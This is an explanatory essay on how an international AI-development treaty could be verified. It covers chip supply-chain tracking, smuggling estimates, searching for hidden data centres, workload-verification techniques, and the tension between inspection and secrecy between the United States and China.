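Nvidia designs most AI chips. Factories print the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. Each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips.

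A new chip factory is much harder to hide than a new uranium enrichment plant. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain and filled it with centrifuges it could make itself. A secret chip factory would need machines that only one company sells. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that no state could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. They add that if chip tracking failed, governments could, as a last resort, halt production completely by closing a handful of plants.

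Astral Codex Ten calls control of new chips "easy" because all the relevant companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. That seems too optimistic about the politics. A supply chain with few manufacturers is easy to monitor, but it also gives a few governments the power to block monitoring. Under Plan A, Chinese auditors would help inspect the factories. The most important ones are in Taiwan, whose government has obvious reasons to refuse inspectors from a country that claims its territory.

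### Counting chips and tracing their owners

Detection would start at the factory. Inspectors could install cameras, count the parts at each stage of production, and watch workers destroy the defective ones. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so the count can balance exactly, unlike measurements of the powders and liquids in a nuclear plant. Inspectors could also check the chip count against shipments of memory, which come from a different company. Suppose memory makers ship enough in a year for 1,000,000 chips, and the packaging plant reports 940,000 finished chips and 40,000 scrapped ones. Inspectors would then know that memory for 20,000 chips is unaccounted for, and could ask where it went.

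If this works, no new chips can reach a hidden site, and inspectors only have to find the chips that already existed when the treaty began. This makes the opening inventory very important. Inspectors caught North Korea's false first nuclear declaration because plutonium carries a physical record of its age. Chips carry no such record, so inspectors would have to reconstruct past production from factory logs and purchases of memory and machine parts.

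Sales records would come next. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, report that public sources identify the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A government could trace more than outside researchers because it can order companies to hand over customer lists.

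An owner's name doesn't reveal where the chips are, though. Epoch AI has identified buildings that house only about 15% of the world's stock, but it looked just for the largest sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, finding existing chips would be only slightly harder than controlling new ones, while Koopmanschap and Barten consider it the part of a treaty most likely to fail. They may both be right, because a search can find nearly all the chips fairly easily and still miss the last few per cent, which may be all a cheating state needs.

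Chips could eventually report their own location. A server in a known place sends a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist a capable government were at least two years away. The method also can't find a chip whose owner never connects it to the network. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives location tracking only a supporting role.

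### Looking for buildings

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it has to remove. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the huge chillers that do this are the main reason large sites are easy to find from space. Infrared images can also show heat coming off a building. A state could not hide a site the size of OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, from satellites for long. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates that the site draws 824 MW and holds the equivalent of about a million H100s.

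Smaller sites are harder to find. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW and need large water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A thousand can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on a test of an automated image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, as the paper acknowledges.

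Even a data centre above 10 MW is harder to find in a whole country than to recognise in a single image. About 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At that rate, a country with five million such buildings would have 150,000 with cooling towers to check. A 10 MW data centre stands out more than most of these because it needs a tall array of towers on the ground, but analysts would still need other evidence before accusing anyone.

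Satellite images are more dependable for checking declared sites than for finding undeclared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and found that the images did not always match the companies' announcements.

As chips improve, more computing power also fits under the 10 MW threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years, instead of 10,000. This would matter less under a treaty that reliably tracked new chips, because a hidden site would have to use old ones.

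Electricity records can narrow the search, since AI training draws steady power day and night while most businesses use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden project is also harder to spot in a country that generates more electricity. By the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW would be about 90% of Britain's power supply, so a hidden 1 GW project would use about 3%. China generates more than 30 times as much electricity as Britain, so the same project there would use less than 0.1%.

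Other states can use satellites without a suspected government's permission, but that government can withhold or falsify its electricity records. Power monitoring would therefore mainly help catch companies that cheat without their government's knowledge, unless the treaty gave inspectors direct access to the grid.

### Inspectors and informants

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. An inspector inside a building can recognise AI chips quickly, but choosing which buildings to inspect is difficult. Inspecting every data centre would be intrusive and mostly useless. Scher and Thiergart point out that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, and that some sites run governments' classified networks. They would rather track chips from the factory and search for secret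 buildings as a backup.

People may be the best source of leads. Besides whistleblowers and interviews, Scher and colleagues suggest watching the repair trade, because broken chips need fixing. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips. But a small data centre needs few staff, and no defector exposed Biopreparat for 15 years. In its scenario, AI Futures Project expects reliable lie detectors and other new technology to rule out hidden projects by 2040. No such lie detector exists today, so a treaty signed soon could not depend on one.

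Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. They could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### The case that chips are easy to hide

Chips may still be harder to police than uranium. The processors that train frontier models also run chatbots, weather forecasts, drug research and film effects, so owning a thousand of them is normal. Removing chips from a building also leaves no trace like the uranium particles that inspectors found at the site of Syria's bombed reactor. Inspectors who arrive late may find only empty racks and an unusually large cooling system.

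A large training run also doesn't have to happen in one place. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for many steps and then exchange much less data. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that DeepMind had found a way to train across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It noted that much AI policy assumes that governments can control development by watching large data centres.

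Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 H100 chips spread over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They suggest that this might cost 30% more than using a single site, which a government could easily afford. They want verification to make a forbidden run at least 100 times slower or more expensive, far more than the 30% that spreading out the chips might add.

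But spreading the chips out also gives inspectors more chances to find a site. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings that could plausibly hold 5,000 chips each, and inspectors visit 500 of them at random each year. A project in one building has a 2.5% chance of a visit each year, while a project spread across 20 buildings has about a 40% chance of at least one visit in a year and a 78% chance over three years. The larger number of sites also requires 20 sets of deliveries, electricity connections and technicians. So distributed training greatly weakens satellite surveillance but makes random inspections and informants more useful. This comparison assumes that inspectors are allowed to enter any of these buildings, which no existing treaty has allowed in practice between the great powers.

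China's own chip industry is the other main objection. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them, so American and Taiwanese sales records don't show how many exist. If China wouldn't let inspectors into those factories, the United States would have to estimate their output from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, but China would have to agree to this or be forced to comply. Export controls worsen the problem over time by giving China a strong reason to build a supply chain that depends on no other country.

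### How chips compare with weapons materials

| | Scarcity | Civilian use | Detectable signs | Time to a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Very scarce, and needs enrichment or reprocessing | Power and research reactors | Radiation, and particles that are hard to clean up | About a month from weapons-grade material, and a year from low-enriched uranium |
| Chemical agents | Ingredients are common, finished agents rare | Very wide for the ingredients | Persistent traces, but only at close range | Weeks or months in a suitable plant |
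| Pathogens | A small sample is enough | Vaccines, medicine and research | Almost none from outside the building | Weeks to grow a stock |
| AI chips | Few makers, but millions already sold | Very wide | Heat and power at large sites, little at small ones | Weeks or months for one training run |

New chips most resemble fissile material, since a few plants make all of them and inspectors could watch those plants. Existing chips are more like industrial chemicals, because millions are in legitimate use and they leave no distinctive trace. The times in the table are also less comparable than they look, because making the fissile material was usually the slowest part of a bomb programme, whereas a state that hides chips before a treaty starts already has what it needs from that stage. How long it would then take to develop something dangerous depends on its researchers as well as its chips.

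Hidden chips wear out, unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years. If a tenth of them failed each year and the owner could not replace them, about 59% would still work after five years. MIRI's researchers think this would help a treaty, though they know of no good estimate of the failure rate. But better algorithms could easily outweigh the loss of chips. At the historical rate of progress, the compute needed for a given model would fall 243-fold in the same five years, so chip failures would help much more if the treaty also slowed research.

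### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the ban on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

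Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts haven't settled most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts them.

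Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators and journalists notice, and this guess matters most. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI chose a median of 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows how little direct evidence there is.

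The other method starts from the market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, so Epoch AI multiplied a likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a likely volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases, and the final estimate blends the two. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both rely heavily on journalism and probably count some of the same chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Epoch AI borrowed parts of that model, so its estimate isn't independent of the think tank's either.

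C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual chips in public documents and found far fewer. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 540 chips at $25,000 each. C4ADS did not try to estimate the total number of smuggled chips and says its findings almost certainly understate it. If Epoch AI's median is right, about one smuggled chip in a thousand shows up in such documents.

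### How many could stay hidden under a treaty

A researcher at MIRI guesses that a treaty's inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, including chips a state hid beforehand and gaming processors adapted for AI. He says nobody knows the real number.

AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began a competent effort a year before a deal in 2029. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without subtracting any that are detected later. The hidden project in the scenario itself is smaller, with about 500,000. Astral Codex Ten expects 1.5% to stay hidden, which is just above the top of the range.

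| Estimate | What it counts | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Number | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.5% to 8% |
| MIRI | Chips left unmonitored under a treaty | 20 million | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% |
| AI Futures Project | Chips that China could divert before a 2029 deal | 200 million | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |

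The figure of 20 million is the number of chips companies had sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that about 16 million were in operation. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million chips at the start of 2029. That difference explains most of the apparent conflict between MIRI and AI Futures Project. AI Futures Project's median is three times MIRI's highest number, but it is only about 0.75% of the world's chips, a share well inside MIRI's range.

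The treaty's purpose determines whether the number of hidden chips or their share of the world's total matters more. If the treaty is meant to stop everyone from building a superintelligence until developers can do so safely, as the MIRI draft is, the number matters more, because 1.5 million hidden chips are just as dangerous in a world with 200 million chips as in one with 20 million. The share matters more if the treaty only has to keep secret projects behind lawful ones.

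Epoch AI's figure is higher as a share because it counts chips that crossed a border against the American government's wishes. Most of their owners in China had no need to hide them, whereas the other two estimates count chips that would have to stay hidden from inspectors for years.

### What smuggling shows about a treaty

Chip smuggling would probably be much rarer under a treaty that China joined and meant to keep than it is under export controls, where it diverts about 3% of the world's chips. One country imposes export controls on another, and selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers who advertised them online. Under the treaty, China's own police would be looking for those dealers. A company that bought smuggled chips would also have to hide the data centre from its own government, its electricity supplier and its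 staff.

The smuggling record would be more worrying if the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) relays a press report that China's spy agency is running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced chips. If so, the state already has people who know how to acquire chips without leaving obvious records and who could do the same for a secret project. The smuggling routes run through several countries, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would also need help from governments such as Malaysia's and Singapore's.

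The smuggling cases suggest that large diversions come to light, but late. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, and their indictment became public about a year later. That may be soon enough to punish a smuggler but too late for a treaty, since a single training run can take a few months.

Chips that smugglers have already delivered would be a problem from the first day of a treaty. American records don't show where they went, and a Chinese company might not want to admit having them. An amnesty would help. If owners could declare smuggled chips without punishment, most would have little reason to keep them secret, and inspectors could treat any that turned up later as evidence of cheating.

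The United States could hide the same number of chips as China with less disruption, although most of this debate is about Chinese cheating. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To hide 200,000, it would have to set aside a tenth of its supply, and its companies would notice the shortage. A country with 14 million would lose only 1.4%. American companies also bought their chips legally, so no smuggling investigation would expose the diversion. American whistleblowers and journalists might make up for this, but a Chinese negotiator is unlikely to rely on them.

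Governments could reduce the number of hidden chips by recording sales before they agree on anything else. If the stock of chips grows from 20 million to 200 million in three years, it slightly more than doubles each year. A register that began at the end of 2026 would then cover nearly four-fifths of the chips that existed at the start of 2029. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already recommends that the US Commerce Department track sales of American chips. Those records would provide much of the register without a treaty. Only China could record the chips that Huawei sells at home.

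## Can inspectors check declared chips without learning secrets?

Most of the computing power a cheating state could use would be in buildings that inspectors already knew about. If China used 5% of its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents for forbidden work, that would be 100,000, which is well within MIRI's range for the number of chips inspectors would fail to find. Counting chips would not expose this kind of cheating, because the same chips can run a chatbot and later train a forbidden model.

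*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to establish that declared chips did the work their owner reported, that the rules allowed this work, and that the owner left nothing out. They would also have to establish that no large group of chips is missing from the declarations. A cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance that this check catches a violation. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations on declared chips but only 30% of hidden data centres, a cheat would hide a data centre, and raising the 90% to 99% would not make detection more likely.

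### Switching the chips off

A chip without power can't train anything, and inspectors can confirm that a chip is unpowered without seeing any code, data or model. They could disconnect the racks, seal them as nuclear inspectors seal containers, install cameras, and return periodically to check the seals. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if they had access to the buildings. The host would reveal little beyond the number and location of its chips, which it would already have declared.

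Shutting down data centres to stop AI training would also stop everything else their chips do. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let them turn back on. A partial shutdown would preserve some of the chips' other uses. In an illustrative breakdown in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), an AI company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Inspectors could seal the research share and leave the rest running, but they would then have to check that the remaining chips really were serving customers.

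Seals also don't prevent an open breach, since a government that expelled the inspectors could have all its chips running again within days or weeks.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to leave chips on while making them nearly useless for large training runs. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry the text that models produce, since 100,000 words a second is only about 0.6 megabytes a second. But one training update for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes. At that speed, sending one update would take almost four days, and a training run needs many thousands. Training methods that exchange a hundredth as much data would cut the four days to about an hour, so negotiators would have to account for those methods when setting the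 limit.

This approach needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code, but it doesn't restrict what happens inside a group of chips. At half their rated speed, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit in 18 days and its pre-training limit in about six months, so the groups would have to be smaller or the treaty's limits higher.

These checks, called inference-only verification, aim to show that chips only run approved models. AI 2040 recommends developing them first, and checks on permitted training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying too heavily on inference-only checks. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Inference-only checks could be enough for a halt, while Plan A eventually needs both kinds. Running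 a model can also be risky. Daley points out that giving a reasoning model more computing time can add new abilities without any new training.

### Six ways to check chips that are running

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others.

| Approach | What inspectors would examine | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | Which code, data and model produced a result |
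| Network taps | A random sample of the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Whether the chips did more work than the owner declared |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Whether people who did the work dispute the declaration |
| Interviews | Answers to questions agreed in advance | Contradictions between staff, or with the records |
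| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, computer break-ins | Any kind of violation, without the host's consent |

Security features in the chip would give inspectors the clearest view, because every other method infers from outside what a chip is doing. Secure boot, one such feature, lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software signed a record of each job, inspectors could later confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced related features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

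The method assumes that these features would withstand a government that owns the chip and can do anything to it in private. Such features have a poor record. In 2020, a group that included a graduate student broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about five times that many. The inspecting side would also have to trust the factory, which is difficult if the factory is in the rival's country.

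Under a more ambitious version, chips would block forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly received permission to continue. Even a hidden data centre would then be useless. But whoever issued the permissions could also switch off another country's computers, so the proposals require several parties to approve any such action.

Network taps and physical sensors avoid some of this trouble because they are separate devices that both sides could inspect and technicians could add to existing chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts check whether it fits the declared job. The most thorough taps would have to capture all traffic between chips. The hardware that carries it is often proprietary or sealed in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps placed further out would capture less. They also need unencrypted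 traffic or a shared key, which could weaken the data centre's security.

Sensors can help inspectors compare how long chips were busy with how long the declared jobs should have taken. Suppose inspectors examine a 90-day period at a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which have 21.6 million chip-hours available in that time. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy almost the whole time, and the declared jobs should have taken 20.5 million chip-hours, then about 1.1 million, or 5%, are unexplained. The declared jobs may have run less efficiently than the inspectors expected. But in 1.1 million chip-hours, H100s running at half their peak speed could also perform 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the MIRI draft's ceiling.

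Sensors may therefore be precise enough for some treaties but not others. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they think methods that observe chips from outside suit agreements that can tolerate significant errors. They also expect those errors to matter more as algorithms improve and the number of chips grows, since the same percentage of unexplained compute could then produce a more dangerous model.

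Even a perfect total would not show whether the chips did the declared job or another of the same size. Inspectors could check by repeating parts of the declared job. A developer would save its model at regular points during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen intervals between those points to see whether they got about the same result. If 5% of 1,000 intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would have about a 96% chance of including at least one false interval, using roughly 6% of the original compute. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false interval when they repeat it, and how to detect invented records reliably is still an open research problem.

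Equipping the world's data centres would also be a large job. One sensor for each chip would mean millions of devices. One for each rack would be much cheaper but less precise. If a rack holds 64 chips, 20 million chips would need about 310,000 sensors.

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. An inspector could privately show an employee the company's declaration and ask whether it is true, and the treaty could provide for anonymous reports and rewards. Hundreds of people usually know something about a frontier project. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. Interviews could also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, if their answers conflict. Both reports and interviews assume that a violator can't confine the work to a few loyal people, which will be easier if AI does more of the engineering. National intelligence agencies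 can gather evidence without the host state's permission, but they may be unable to share it.

Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. According to an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, changing the design of an existing chip normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. That gives inspectors another chance to catch a government that tries to build a weakness into its chips.

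*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) uses a simpler division into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the ordinary meaning of those terms, interviews and audits are oversight, repeated calculations and cryptographic certificates are proof, and sensors and chip features are infrastructure. The paper presents the three as complementary, which seems right, since people can notice a suspicious project even when it matches the records, and instruments work even when people are afraid to report what they see. Three methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if they failed independently. Two hardware methods in the same building would probably catch fewer violations than if they failed independently, because the same government controls the site.

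### Auditing a company's compute accounts

Dean and Larsen propose a scheme that relies more on records than on new devices. An AI company would log the chip type, the duration and the user for every job run on its chips. Depending on the kind of job, the log would also include the model, code or data. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

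Sorting projects is difficult because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, and admit that a precise definition is hard to give. To let outsiders check the sorting, the company would describe about 30 of the projects it had not classed as capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

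Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of this scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure comes from their analysis, not from a trial.

An error of 6% would be tolerable for some purposes. In the paper's example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, including some customer traffic that it uses for training. A company that is slowing down spends 20%. If 6% of all its compute were in the wrong category, the true figure could be 26%. That is almost a third more capabilities work than it reported, but still so far below 66% that an auditor could easily tell the company had slowed down. A ban on capabilities work would be harder to check, because the same error at a company with a million chips would leave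 60,000 of them unaccounted for.

The proposal is also mainly about companies. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal penalties, for instance by making the reports part of a company's financial disclosures, and the risks they list include dishonest executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. Legal penalties won't deter a company whose government has ordered the violation. The United Nations brief argues generally that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Under a treaty, at least some of the auditors would have to answer to the other side, and they would read a detailed account of how a rival develops its most valuable technology.

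### What a rival learns by looking

Daley summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's general explanation of why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough of the other's activity to judge whether the other is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can reassure one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists.

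Suppose the United States needs at least 20 inspections a year before it will trust China. China values the treaty at 30 units and loses secrets worth 2 units in each inspection, so it would accept no more than 15. The two governments would fail to reach a deal, even though both want the treaty and neither plans to cheat. If better methods halved the loss from each inspection, any number from 20 to 30 would suit both.

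The problem is worst when states can't see enough from outside and have to inspect sites where forbidden and permitted work happen together. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, explain that whether a technology requires such inspections depends on how easily observers can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how far it is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

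Daley places AI data centres between these cases. They are large industrial sites that are fairly easy to find, but one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites serve the armed forces.

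The choice of rules can reduce this problem. If a treaty banned only military AI, inspectors would have to find out what each model was for. The MIRI draft limits the size of a training run regardless of who benefits from it, so inspectors mainly need to measure how large each run is. But Scher and colleagues would have developers hand over their code for every monitored run, which would reveal a great deal. They can accept this partly because the runs they permit are far behind the frontier. Plan A deals with the research secrets by having companies publish their algorithms, but the models' parameters and the government's own uses of AI would still need protection.

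Even a list of addresses is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Both could retaliate after an attack, as the United States and China can today. Iran could not retaliate on the same scale, and it now cites the bombing of its declared sites as a reason to refuse inspections.

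### Why better checks can make agreement harder

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that these problems reinforce each other in AI. The argument concerns a modest treaty that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Daley gives three warnings.

One is that evidence of compliance and valuable secrets come through the same channel, as Coe and Vaynman's account implies.

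Better analysis also helps spies as much as it helps inspectors. Suppose inspectors receive only a short weekly report confirming that a laboratory has kept to the rules. A capable AI system could combine a year of these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of chip deliveries, and work out how often the laboratory starts a new experiment or how reliable its data centres are. Future systems could extract more from the same stored reports, so a government that expects AI to improve quickly should be reluctant to hand over even data that seem harmless today.

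Daley also warns, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. One example was the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections. Another concerned the risk that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The muffling effect was real, but using it in secret would have required favourable geology and a great deal of suspicious digging. Opponents of a complete test ban treated this risk as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult such cheating would be. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon.

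Fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the treaty on the other side use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI speeds this up by making each side better at drawing conclusions from scraps of data, so a technically better monitoring system could leave the two governments further from a deal.

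Daley argues convincingly that the loop exists, but such a loop can stop on its own. Suppose the Americans ask for ten additional kinds of record. For every two records they request, China withholds one that it would otherwise have provided, and the Americans make one further request for each record withheld. They will then make 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 requests in all. If China withheld more than one record per request, the demands would grow until the talks failed. Daley gives no evidence about which case is more likely. It probably depends on relations between the two governments as well as on the technology, and they might tolerate more doubt at the start if they made the deal in a crisis.

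The argument also assumes that both governments want some agreement, which may not be true of one that expects a decisive advantage from AI.

### Ways to reveal less

Most proposals try to separate the evidence of compliance from other information. Daley calls this "filterability". The inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so it doesn't have to trust them to ignore what they weren't supposed to see.

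Confidential computing is one way to check declared chips without exposing secrets. Both governments first examine a test program. The developer then supplies its model in encrypted form, the inspectors supply their test questions, and a protected part of the chip runs only the agreed program. It signs the result, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". One answer a day adds up to 365 bits a year, or less than 50 bytes, while the parameters of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes. So this method could protect a model from theft very well. It would not by itself stop a rival from learning about the developer's schedule from the timing of the tests, and it relies on chip security that researchers have often broken.

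The two sides could also run the tests in a building they guard together. The inspecting side would supply and secure the computers so that it could trust the results. The developer's side would control the exits, block radio signals and check that only the agreed information left. Baker and colleagues call these sites trusted clusters. Inspectors would not have to rely on the inspected state's own chips, although they may still need a few chips of the same kind to reproduce that state's work exactly. States would have to build the clusters first, and Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order".

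Taps and sensors raise a similar difficulty, because a device that watches a rival's chips could secretly sabotage them or record more than it should. The usual answer is for both countries to use the same simple design, publish it, supervise its manufacture and take a random sample of devices apart. If someone had altered 1% of the devices, dismantling 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But that assumes engineers can recognise an altered device. Baker and colleagues list checking that a finished chip matches its published design among the open problems.

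States can also agree to exchange reports instead of raw data. In Daley's version, a joint technical body would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with the inventory, and ask for access to a site only if it found a discrepancy. New START inspectors did something similar when they counted warheads under soft covers. But checking a training run is much harder than counting warheads, and narrower reports leave more doubt.

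These ideas have some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for records that show any tampering and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's parameters or data. Daley accepts that cryptography can provide such proofs in principle, but notes that a proof can't determine how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

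### Accepting the leaks

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues instead that governments could place human inspectors inside AI companies now, without waiting for privacy-preserving technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, and have unrestricted but read-only access to the company's systems, including internal messages, code and records of chip use. Most of the systems they would need already exist, since companies keep logs of their experiments and many record their employees' screens.

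Inspectors with that much access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified from power readings, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The commentary acknowledges that the companies' secrets would leak, but argues that they leak anyway, because employees change jobs, companies publish research, and determined governments can bribe staff or break into networks.

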